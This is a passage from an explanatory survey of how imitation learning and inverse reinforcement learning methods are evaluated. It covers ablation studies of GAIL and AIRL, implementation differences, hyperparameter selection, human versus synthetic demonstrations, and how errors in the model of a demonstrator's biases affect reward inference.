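Gleave and colleagues encouraged researchers to report EPIC alongside policy-based scores. Some later IRL evaluations still rely on simpler correlations, including those of IQ-Learn by Garg and colleagues and EvIL by Sapora and colleagues. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) adds a term based on EPIC to the objective used to train its rewards. A reward's EPIC distance is weaker evidence of quality if the method that produced it was optimising a related quantity.

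*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when a dataset includes the true rewards, because they don't require training a policy. This is sensible, but a distance can't replace retraining when the goal is a working policy. EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all remove shaping before comparing rewards, so they can't be used to tell which of two equivalent rewards would be easier to learn from.

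## Large ablation studies and reimplementations of published methods

Every published score for GAIL or AIRL comes from a particular implementation, and two implementations of the same method can behave very differently. Beyond the method's main idea, each implementation involves dozens of smaller decisions, such as the size of the networks, the RL algorithm and the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves a network. Researchers call these settings *hyperparameters*. If one family of methods scores higher than another, it may be based on a better idea, or it may just have better settings or fewer bugs.

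### More than 500,000 trained agents

An *ablation study* removes or swaps parts of a method to find out which ones affect the results. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran one on adversarial imitation. They wrote a program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including which of four RL algorithms to use and which of seven ways to regularise the discriminator, and trained over 500,000 agents with it. With the right settings, the program behaves much like AIRL or DAC.

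Five of the ten tasks used the usual walking robots, with demonstrations from synthetic experts. The other five used the simulated Adroit hand. One was twirling a pen, with a synthetic expert. The other four were opening a door and hammering a nail, each once with a synthetic expert and once with human demonstrations. The agents learned from every twentieth step of 11 demonstrations per task.

Orsini and colleagues drew every setting at random and independently for each agent, whereas most ablations change one setting and hold the rest fixed. Their first experiment varied 57 settings across more than 120,000 agents. They then dropped the options that were clearly bad and ran a second experiment, which varied 43 settings across more than 250,000 further agents. Most of their conclusions come from the second experiment.

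They tested each policy ten times during training and averaged the normalised returns, so a fast learner scores higher than a slow one that ends up equally good. They judged each option, such as a particular RL algorithm, by the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. The chance that 13 randomly chosen agents all score below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about 51%, so the figure is roughly what a researcher could expect from trying 13 random settings and keeping the best. This seems a sensible standard, because an average would include many absurd combinations of settings and a maximum would mostly reflect luck.

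### What mattered and what didn't

One of the most important choices was whether to normalise the inputs, which means rescaling each number the robot observes to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This often mattered much more than the reward formula or the RL algorithm. Its effect was also unpredictable, as normalisation helped a great deal in some environments and did harm in others. Orsini and colleagues point out that papers sometimes don't mention such low-level details.

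The discriminator's learning rate also mattered, but only in combination with other choices. With no regulariser, the best rate was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the RL algorithms (0.0001 to 0.0003). Most of the regularisers made the discriminator much less sensitive to its learning rate. An experimenter who fixed the rate at 0.0001 and compared regularisers could easily conclude that regularisation is essential, when a lower rate would have given much of the same benefit.

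An earlier study, *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared regularisers under a single configuration and found that the gradient penalty was necessary for good performance. But Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without any explicit regulariser on the four walking robots that both studies used. Regularisation did help on harder tasks, such as Humanoid and the Adroit hand. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, performed best overall, but dropout and weight decay, two standard tools from supervised learning, were close behind. On Ant, the comparison also depended on the method used to normalise the discriminator's inputs.

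Absorbing states also affect how GAIL's reward compares with AIRL's. Without them, GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), did much better than the alternatives in environments where episodes can end early, largely because an always-positive reward encourages long episodes. When absorbing states were added, this advantage disappeared, and AIRL's formula did best in every environment with a synthetic expert. Two careful papers could therefore rank the formulas in opposite orders because only one of them used absorbing states.

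Starting from a cloned policy barely helped, because the untrained discriminator soon made that policy worse. Three RL algorithms that reuse old experience performed about equally well, and all three needed far less simulation than PPO, which mostly learns from fresh experience.

Random search favours options that work under many settings, so an option that works only under specific settings would look worse than it is, even if those settings are well known. Orsini and colleagues checked for this bias among the regularisers by giving each one its own best settings, and the ranking stayed the same. They are less sure about FAIRL, a reward formula they dropped after it did badly in the first experiment. Its inventors had already warned that it was sensitive to hyperparameters.

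The study also evaluates only policies trained alongside the discriminator. AIRL's discriminator includes a term for the policy's action probabilities, which significantly hurt performance, mainly because it works badly with soft actor-critic (SAC). But Fu and colleagues added this term to recover a transferable reward, not to speed up imitation, so the finding is not evidence against the rewards that AIRL learns.

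### Three programs called GAIL

Random search can compare settings within one program, but it can't compare that program with others. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tested several programs on tasks so simple that a failure points to its cause. The tests included three implementations of GAIL, from the imitation library, the Stable Baselines library, and Justin Fu, who also wrote the original code for AIRL. Each result is an average over 15 training runs.

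In two of the tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop at once. The demonstrations come from an optimal expert.

The versions from the two libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. Fu's version succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. So each program had a bias toward long or short episodes that was strong enough to override the demonstrations. On Hopper, where staying up longer earns more, either library's version would have an advantage unrelated to imitation.

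Two implementations of AIRL also gave different results. In the Parabola task, the agent moves sideways at a constant speed and must adjust its height to follow a randomly drawn curve. The imitation library's AIRL came close to the expert, while Fu's did worse than random. Behavioural cloning (BC) was close to random, so whether AIRL beats it on this task depends on the implementation.

These tasks are far from realistic, and Freire and colleagues intend them to supplement larger benchmarks, much as programmers test small pieces of code before running the whole program. One task checks for a flaw in a method's theory rather than its code. The agent can take a safe route worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the same goal half the time and to a loss of 100 otherwise. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5. But some methods derived from maximum-entropy IRL implicitly assume that the expert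 can choose how chance events turn out, so they may infer that the expert's reward favours the shortcut, an error that tuning would not fix.

### A benchmark from one tested library

*IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the imitation library, whose seven algorithms share as much code as possible. For example, GAIL and AIRL differ only in the discriminator. Automated tests cover 98% of the code. The table gives each method's average returns over five training runs.

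| Policy | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 298 | 2,673 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 294 | 2,643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 276 | 722 |
| Cloning | 1,953 | 3,446 | 2,243 | 283 | 2,512 |

AIRL does at least as well as GAIL on HalfCheetah and Hopper but appears broken on Ant and Walker, so a comparison using only one of these pairs would give a misleading result. Behavioural cloning has normalised scores between 0.84 and 0.99 and beats AIRL on four of the five robots, although its lead on HalfCheetah is negligible.

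Fu and colleagues reported that AIRL succeeded on an ant, but Gleave and colleagues caution that the AIRL paper used a custom version of the robot, while theirs is the standard one with small changes. AIRL's poor score on Ant is therefore not clearly a failed replication. The AIRL paper did not test Walker. AIRL may not suit these two robots, or the program may have had poor settings for them, and we can't tell which from the table.

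The results for DAgger, which aren't in the table, are another reason to be careful. DAgger repeatedly asks the expert what to do in states its own policy reaches, so it gets more help than cloning. It came close to the expert or beat it on four of the robots, but scored only 442 on Hopper, where cloning scored 2,243. Extra help shouldn't cut the score to a fifth, so the setup is a more likely cause than the method itself.

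All five robots in this benchmark had fixed-length episodes, so a preference for long or short episodes could not affect the scores. This is an improvement, but it also makes the library's Hopper slightly different from the one in most other papers.

### The same methods in five papers

The next table compares GAIL and AIRL on two robots across papers. The scores for Ho and Ermon and for Gleave and colleagues are normalised returns. The other three papers don't give a random policy's return, so their scores are the method's return divided by the expert's. Normalising these scores would make little difference, except that AIRL's 0.09 on Ant would become −0.05.

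| Paper | GAIL, Hopper | AIRL, Hopper | GAIL, Ant | AIRL, Ant | Expert's return, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon (2016) | 1.01 | – | 0.76 | – | 4,228 |
| Ni and colleagues (2020) | – | 0.01 | – | 0.00 | 5,926 |
| Garg and colleagues (2021) | 0.92 | – | 0.49 | – | 4,700 |
| Gleave and colleagues (2022) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 2,408 |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5,926 |

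GAIL's scores on Hopper agree well, but its scores on Ant range from 0.17 to 0.90, partly because the experts differed. GAIL scored 0.49 in Garg and colleagues' experiment and 0.90 in Gleave and colleagues', mostly because the second expert was only about half as good. GAIL's returns in the two experiments were nearly the same, at 2,299 and 2,126.

The two scores of 0.17 are also misleading. They correspond to returns of 997 for GAIL and 991 for AIRL, about what a robot would earn from Ant's survival bonus by standing still for 1,000 steps. Three other methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison earned between 920 and 980 on Ant. Most of these policies probably learned little more than how to stay upright.

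AIRL's scores on Hopper differ widely between studies. The number of demonstrations doesn't explain this, since Ni and colleagues got 0.01 with 1, 4 and 16 of them. Episode length may explain some of the difference, because AIRL's early rewards can encourage a Hopper to fall, and falling did not end the episode in Gleave and colleagues' version. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, AIRL earned 13.5, about as much as a random policy that falls almost at once.

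But this can't be the whole explanation, because in experiments by Ni and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, AIRL also reached only about a fifth of the expert's return on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early. Gleave and colleagues' AIRL matched the expert on HalfCheetah. To make the comparison fair, Ni and colleagues had rewritten AIRL to use SAC, the same RL algorithm as the other methods. Orsini and colleagues later found that AIRL's special term works badly with SAC. If the rewritten version kept this term, the switch to SAC may have severely hurt AIRL's performance.

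All three sources agree on only one result, that AIRL fails on the standard Ant. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single number in the table because the experiments differ in many other ways.

#### A recent rerun of f-IRL

Dedicated replications are rare, and much of the recent evidence comes from papers that rerun older methods as baselines. Chen and colleagues compared their method, PIRO, with f-IRL, using the same demonstrations as the f-IRL paper. Both papers used one demonstration per robot. The table shows returns as a share of the expert's.

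| Method and source | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, original paper | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, rerun | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| PIRO | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

In the rerun, PIRO scores about nine times as high as f-IRL on Hopper, but no higher than f-IRL's original score. On the other three robots, PIRO beats even the original scores, so it may well be an improvement, but a much smaller one than the rerun suggests.

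Chen and colleagues kept the original hyperparameters except for batch size and number of training steps, which they made the same for every method. They also used a newer version of the simulated robots. Either change could have hurt f-IRL. Equal training steps limit how much computation each method gets, but a method that needs longer to converge will look like a failure if it is stopped early.

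### Settings chosen with the hidden reward

Researchers must choose hyperparameters for all of these experiments, and they usually choose the ones that give the highest return under the true reward. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) object in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that this reward is supposed to be unknown. If users had it, they could train a policy on it directly, without demonstrations.

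They measured how much the practice matters for three methods: cloning, adversarial imitation, and PWIL, which rewards an agent by a fixed rule for staying close to the demonstrations. For each method in each of nine environments, they trained agents with 100 random combinations of settings, five times each. They then simulated a user who tries 25 of the combinations and keeps the one that scores best on a given measure.

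When the simulated user could see the true return, all three methods matched or beat the expert almost everywhere. Cloning did significantly better than the expert at twirling the pen, which is surprising for a method that only copies the expert. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to selecting the best-scoring settings. If 25 settings are equally good, with an average score of 0.80 and random variation of 0.10 between runs, the best of the 25 will score about 1.00 on average, but a new run with the same settings will still average 0.80.

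Settings chosen for their true return in one environment also often failed in another. The next table shows each method's score on Ant with the settings that Hussenot and colleagues chose for it on the robot named in the column heading.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
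| PWIL | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

With settings chosen on Ant itself, adversarial imitation ties for first place. With settings from any of the other robots it comes last, and the settings that gave it 1.19 on Hopper gave it only 0.12 on Ant. A paper can report that adversarial imitation beats cloning on Ant, and a user who relies on settings from another robot can find the opposite, without either of them having made a mistake. (Hussenot and colleagues gave cloning complete demonstrations, since they saw little practical justification for throwing steps away. Orsini and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, followed the usual convention and kept one step in twenty.)

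#### Choosing settings without the reward

Users can often do without the true return. The most reliable substitute was the optimal-transport distance between the states the policy visits and those in the demonstrations. When the simulated users chose both the method and its settings by this distance, their policies performed about as well as the expert on both the walking robots and the Adroit hand. But for each method taken separately, choosing settings by any substitute gave much worse results on the Adroit tasks than choosing them by the true return.

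Comparing the policy's actions with the expert's in recorded states worked less well. For adversarial imitation, the return under the *learned* reward usually worked even less well. The learned reward keeps changing during training, and its scale often depends on the settings, so a higher return in one run doesn't mean the policy is better than in another.

This is useful for choosing a policy, but state distances don't show whether the learned reward is good. The problem may be more serious for rewards, since experimenters sometimes tune them against the same measure used to evaluate them. *SynIL* (2026), which estimates a reward from imperfect demonstrations, describes adjusting one setting by hand to get the highest correlation with the true reward. A high correlation on the same data would be partly due to the tuning.

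Researchers also still commonly use the true return to choose policy settings. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), a study of tasks for two robot arms, tested each set of candidate settings ten times during training and recorded its highest average reward. For each method, it then searched for the settings that maximised this value. Tuning every method this way is fairer than tuning only a favourite, but the results still show how the methods perform for users who can see the reward.

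### Untuned baselines and too few runs

Researchers often compare a new method with baselines that nobody has tuned for the task. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for instance, compares a method whose settings were chosen for the paper's tasks with GAIL and AIRL run on the hyperparameters their inventors had suggested. Using suggested hyperparameters is a natural choice and saves a lot of computation, but Hussenot and colleagues' table shows how badly adversarial imitation can do with settings borrowed from another robot.

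Small numbers of training runs make it harder to tell whether a difference is real. Gleave and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of the usual form,

mean ± t × s/√n,

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation between them, and t is a multiplier that grows quickly when n is small. With 30 runs, the interval extends 0.37 standard deviations either side of the mean. With five it extends 1.24, with three 2.5, and with two about 9. Ni and colleagues used three runs and Chen and colleagues five. Orsini and colleagues used 30 for their final comparison of regularisers.

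Some new work still relies on very few training runs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), published in November, tests its models on highway driving with three training runs each, except for the standard AIRL baseline and one AIRL variant, which had two. It reports each run separately, so readers can see the spread, but a confidence interval from two runs would be too wide to be much use unless the difference between the methods was very large.

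A badly tuned baseline will fail as consistently over 30 runs as over three, and the narrower confidence interval from 30 runs may make its failure look more convincing.

### Making comparisons fairer

A better way to deal with unequal tuning is to report how each method's score depends on the effort spent on it. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the researchers gave each method random settings and estimated the expected score of the best model out of a fixed number of tries. If a method's scores under N random settings are v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_N, one estimate of the expected best of k tries is

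Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵏ].

The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of k scores drawn at random, with repeats allowed. Suppose a sensitive method scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 under four random settings, and a robust one scores 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.7. The robust method has the higher expected score with one try (0.66 against 0.55), but the sensitive method is ahead with four (0.80 against 0.70). A single row in a results table would not show this, and a user who can make only one or two attempts on a real robot should probably choose the robust method.

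For another experiment in the same paper, the researchers tuned the learning rate on a competing method and used it for every method, including their own. This takes less work than tuning each method separately, and it biases the comparison against the new method, which makes a win more convincing. A loss is harder to interpret because the borrowed learning rate could be the cause.

Shared, tested code such as the imitation library removes another source of error. Gleave and colleagues warn that a weak baseline can produce spurious positive results, and they offer the library partly for this reason. Its algorithms still need tuning, as AIRL's results on Ant and Walker suggest, but researchers who use the same version will compare their methods against the same implementation.

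According to the checklist reproduced in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025), NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, doesn't require researchers to release their code. They must only provide some reasonable way of reproducing the results, such as detailed instructions. That is a weak safeguard for adversarial imitation. Programmers working from a full published description of GAIL still produced implementations that behaved in opposite ways in an environment with three states.

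## Human demonstrators compared with trained agents

With careful tuning and shared code, researchers can determine which method learns best from a given set of demonstrations. In most studies, a synthetic expert produced the demonstrations, and the ranking of methods may change when a person produces them.

A synthetic expert has a known reward, comes close to maximising it, and can produce almost unlimited data once trained. People produce data much more slowly. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top game, contains 27 minutes of human play from a laboratory tournament, or 80,591 steps, alongside 5 million steps from a synthetic expert. The human recordings are also less complete, because *KlaskTron-IL* estimates the players' actions from changes in position. A method given velocities as input could therefore recover each action almost directly from them and appear to imitate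 better than it does.

People also behave differently from trained agents. The commuter might sit at a junction to think, avoid the ring road on Tuesday because it jammed on Monday, and park as soon as the office is close enough. If the commuter waits at the junction for nine steps and turns on the tenth, the most common action there is waiting, so a policy that always copies the most common action never leaves. The commuter may also care about something that the experimenter's reward leaves out, such as the view.

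### Opening a door and hammering a nail

On the door and hammer tasks in the ablation study by Orsini and colleagues, the best settings depended on who had given the demonstrations.

| Choice | Synthetic expert | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | ln D − ln(1 − D), from AIRL | −ln(1 − D), from GAIL |
| Discriminator's input | States and actions | States only |
| Best regulariser | Spectral normalisation among the best | PUGAIL |
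| Size of discriminator | Little effect | Smaller is better |

PUGAIL is a training objective that allows for the possibility that some of the policy's behaviour is already as good as the expert's. Regularisation in general and lower discriminator learning rates both helped more with human demonstrations than with those from trained agents. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's quirks than to a trained agent's.

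They explain the result for the reward formulas by the mismatch that each formula leads the policy to minimise when the discriminator is ideal. Write π(s) and E(s) for the shares of time that the policy and the expert spend in state s. AIRL's formula minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π‖E) = Σ π(s) ln(π(s)/E(s)),

which is infinite if the policy ever visits a state that the expert never does. GAIL's formula minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of KL(π‖M) and KL(E‖M), where M is an equal mixture of π and E. This can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

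The difference matters here because the human demonstrators could stop when they considered the task finished, while the agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps. Suppose that, as a result, a quarter of the agent's steps fall in states that the demonstrations don't contain, and that it otherwise matches them perfectly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.10. The rewards differ similarly. If the discriminator gives one of those extra states a D of 0.001, AIRL's formula gives a reward of −6.9 and GAIL's gives 0.001, so an agent trained with AIRL's formula would be heavily penalized for steps it can't avoid.

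The unequal lengths may also explain why ignoring actions helped. To fill 200 steps, the policy may have to make the person's movements at a different speed, which requires different actions.

These explanations are plausible, but Orsini and colleagues offer them as hypotheses. If they are right, the cause may be the stopping rule rather than anything else about people. An experimenter could test this by cutting a synthetic expert's demonstrations short. If GAIL's formula then did better, early stopping would be enough to explain the result.

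With human demonstrations, a method that inferred exactly what the person wanted could also score lower for it, a problem that synthetic experts avoid. The environment's reward for the door is highest when the door is fully open, and people may have stopped slightly before that. Some of the hammer demonstrations have low returns and are probably failures. Orsini and colleagues still consider the environment's reward a reasonable measure of the policy, and they caution against general conclusions from two tasks. Their results show that a ranking based on synthetic experts can fail to hold for people, but not how often it does. The results also concern policies, so they don't show which formula would recover a better reward from human data.

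### Operators of different skill

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared more kinds of demonstrator. The methods it tested copy behaviour or use offline RL and infer no reward, but the data would pose similar problems for IRL. One dataset came from checkpoints saved while an RL agent was training, one from a single experienced operator, and one from six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced). The table shows success rates, in per cent, for a robot arm that has to move a drink can from one bin to another. BCQ is an offline RL algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions.

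| Source of data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL checkpoints | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 |
| One experienced operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 |

BCQ did best on the machine-generated data and worst on both human datasets. The mixture of poor and good checkpoints in the machine-generated data does not fully explain this difference. Offline RL should benefit from such a mixture because it can use the rewards to tell good behaviour from bad, but BCQ did far worse than cloning on the six operators' data, which was also mixed. It did worse than cloning even on a dataset where one operator deliberately succeeded once and failed once from each of 100 starting positions (44.7%, against 64.0% for cloning). The machine-generated dataset was also larger, which may have helped BCQ.

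Memory is a better-known remedy for human data. It lets a policy represent a person whose actions depend on earlier ones. In the can task, memory raised success by 4 points on the machine data, 5 on the experienced operator's and 14 on the six operators', although two of these scores had reached the ceiling. It helped much more in a long two-arm task, where cloning the experienced operator succeeded in 17.3% of attempts without memory and 71.3% with it. But in the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, memory reduced success from 29.3% to 19.3%.

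The operators' skill made a large difference. When the task was to put a square nut on a rod, cloning succeeded in 58.7% of attempts with 100 demonstrations from the two experienced operators and 22.0% with 100 from the two inexperienced ones. Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced operators' lowered cloning's success rate to 46.7%, but raised that of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Poor demonstrations could therefore appear harmful or useful depending on which method a study used.

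Mandlekar and colleagues also examined how to choose a checkpoint, a version of the policy saved during training. Choosing the one that best predicted held-out human actions, or the last one, gave success rates 10% to 100% below the best checkpoint's. Some of this gap is probably luck, as with the settings Hussenot and colleagues selected, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested about 40 checkpoints per run, with 50 attempts each, and reported the highest score. If all 40 had a true success rate of 50%, the highest score would be about 65%. Luck can't explain the largest gaps, however. Someone with a physical robot also can't run the 2,000 attempts needed to test every checkpoint in a run this way.

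In their study, RL could not solve the harder tasks even with substantial tuning, so those tasks had no synthetic expert. Tests that rely on trained agents therefore leave out some of the tasks for which human demonstrations are most useful.

### Recent comparisons

Newer studies mostly agree that the source of demonstrations matters, but they also show that synthetic demonstrations differ greatly from one another. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten imitation and offline RL algorithms on 114 datasets. They found that algorithm rankings transfer unevenly between sources, which include people, RL agents, hand-written planners and cloned policies. A ranking from one kind of synthetic expert may therefore not hold for another, let alone for people. Only seven of the datasets in the collection they used came from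 people, so there is less evidence about human data than the total number of datasets suggests.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that planners move more smoothly and directly than a human operator would, and that RL may find strategies no person would demonstrate.

*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) reports the largest recent gap between human and synthetic demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned a robot-control model on human demonstrations and, separately, on synthetic ones produced with guidance from a language model. They matched the number of episodes and the training budget and kept only successful synthetic episodes. Average success was 97.7% with human demonstrations and 56.7% with synthetic ones. Statistical differences between the movements in the two sets may explain part of the gap. Lack of variety doesn't seem to be the cause, since the two sets were about equally varied on the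 suite where the researchers measured it. These results suggest that human data are not always harder to learn from than synthetic data.

Researchers can collect fewer human demonstrations by adapting each one to new situations. *ExpertGen* (2026) turned six human trajectories into 1,000 demonstrations, and policies trained on these substantially outperformed policies trained on scripted ones. *Physical AI* reports that a similar system, MimicGen, turned about 200 demonstrations into more than 50,000. But such a system only recombines the strategies in the original demonstrations, and because it discards failures, its output contains few examples of recovery from mistakes. An IRL method trained on this data would have little evidence of what the person wants once something has gone wrong.

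None of these studies measures the quality of a learned reward. For that, experimenters have mostly turned to simulated people.

### Planting a bias in a simulated person

Every IRL method needs a model of how the demonstrator's reward leads to behaviour. Apart from perfect optimality, the usual choice is the *Boltzmann model*, in which

π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)).

Q* is the Q-value of taking an action and then following the best policy, and β measures how rational the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach optimality. If the ring road has a Q-value of −7 and the bridge −10, a commuter with β = 0.5 takes the ring road 82% of the time. The model resembles the maximum-entropy model, but its Q-values include no bonus for varied behaviour.

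In the Boltzmann model, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare and errors have no consistent direction, but people's mistakes are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who doesn't know that people underestimate how long such tasks take might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep.

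Collecting more behaviour isn't enough to find the right model of the demonstrator. As Shah and colleagues recount, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that any reward can explain any behaviour if the observer can choose how to model the demonstrator's planning. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives two reasons for not testing reward inference on real people. People have a mixture of biases, so an experimenter can't assign someone just one. The experimenter also can't learn a person's true reward by asking, because interpreting the answers requires another assumption about how people report what they want. Both studies therefore simulate people whose reward and bias are known.

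Adding random noise is the simplest way to simulate human demonstrations, but it may miss what is distinctive about people. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) added uniform noise to its simulated teachers' demonstrations. At a simulated intersection, these teachers earned an average reward of 13.1, close to real people's 12.3. The researchers nevertheless warn that synthetic data may never capture the kinds of mistakes that real users make. This seems right, because two drivers can lose the same amount of reward by making opposite mistakes.

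Shah and colleagues gave demonstrators systematic biases in 14 × 14 gridworlds. A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead. A naive one failed to foresee that a small nearby reward would tempt it away from a large distant one. Others misjudged how likely a move was to go wrong. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table shows the true reward a planner earned by using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. For the first three columns of results, they used a neural network to approximate the demonstrator's planning. For the last column, they used exact planning and assumed the demonstrator was optimal.

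| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Planning learned from data | Exact, assumed optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning how the demonstrator plans worked best on average, but it needed 7,000 examples in which the reward was already known, and nobody has such examples for a real person. Replacing exact planning with the network also lost about 11 points when the demonstrator was optimal. That loss was larger than the advantage of learning over the Boltzmann assumption.

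The worst results came from treating noisy actions as deliberate. Systematic biases did surprisingly little harm on their own. Without noise, exact planning earned at least 87.5% for every biased demonstrator. Shah and colleagues suspect that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, which is nearly all a planner needs to know in these worlds. The test might therefore miss large errors in the rest of the reward.

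They also tried learning the reward and the way of planning together, without any known rewards. This earned about 86% when the network started as an approximately optimal planner, and close to zero when it started from scratch. One version that started from scratch earned 2.6%, yet it predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions in new gridworlds better than any other method, at 72.4%. The exact planner, which earned 98.1%, predicted only 25.7% of them, partly because several actions are often equally good. So how well a method predicts someone's actions can be a very poor guide to whether it has found their reward.

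### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues asked how much an observer could learn from a biased person if the observer knew the bias exactly. They created biases by changing one part of the value-iteration update at a time. For instance, lowering the discount factor produces short-sightedness, and inflating the probability of good outcomes produces optimism.

They scored inference by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer finally assigns to the true reward. In small random worlds with 64 possible rewards and enough data, every type of bias except one had some setting that gave a lower log loss than perfect rationality. The exception distorted how the person perceived gains and losses.

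Rational people with different rewards may all do the same thing, so their behavior may not reveal which reward they have. In one gridworld, a rational agent walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer square is worth 0 or 1. A short-sighted agent goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1, so its choice reveals the square's value. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, where an observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The observer's log loss was 1.383 when the driver planned seven steps ahead and 0.690 when the driver planned three steps ahead. The lower figure is about what the observer would get by narrowing the four rewards down to two.

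This benefit depends on knowing the bias. An observer that wrongly assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Observers often did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when they knew the type of bias but not its strength, or when they assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

These results look much more alarming than those of Shah and colleagues, but the measures differ. Log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. With 64 equally likely rewards, an observer who learns nothing has a log loss of 4.16, and one who becomes 99.9% sure that the true reward is one of the others has a log loss of 6.91. A planner using the second observer's beliefs might still behave well if the rewards that observer favours have the same best policy as the true one. A scientist who wants to know the true reward would therefore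 care more about log loss than an engineer working in the same environment, for whom the planner's return matters more.

### How small errors can become large ones

Simulated demonstrators have only the biases that researchers thought to include. Skalse and Abate point out that no simple model will fully describe how people act on their preferences, so a method needs to tolerate some error in its model of behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures how far the recovered reward can be from the true one, even when it explains the behaviour perfectly under the assumed model. It uses a STARC distance, scaled so that 0 means the two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order.

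The paper proves that with even a slightly wrong discount factor, no bound below 0.5 is possible on the distance between the recovered and true rewards. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The result covers optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy demonstrators in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

As with the earlier change from 0.9 to 0.5, this happens because shaping cancels only at the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose the commuter can take a direct road with a reward of −12, or go through a junction in two stages with rewards of −5 and −8. The commuter's discount factor is 0.9, so the second route has a return of −12.2 and the commuter takes the direct road. An observer who assumes 0.91 calculates a return of −12.28 for the second route, so also expects the direct road. If the junction has a potential of 1,000, shaping at 0.91 adds 910 to the first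 stage's reward and subtracts 1,000 from the second's, so the rewards become 905 and −1,008.

| Discount factor | Direct road | Via junction, true reward | Via junction, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (assumed) | −12 | −12.28 | −12.28 |
| 0.90 (actual) | −12 | −12.20 | −2.20 |

The observer can't distinguish the two rewards, but the shaped one makes the junction look better by 9.8 at the commuter's actual discount factor. Increasing the potential could make the error arbitrarily large.

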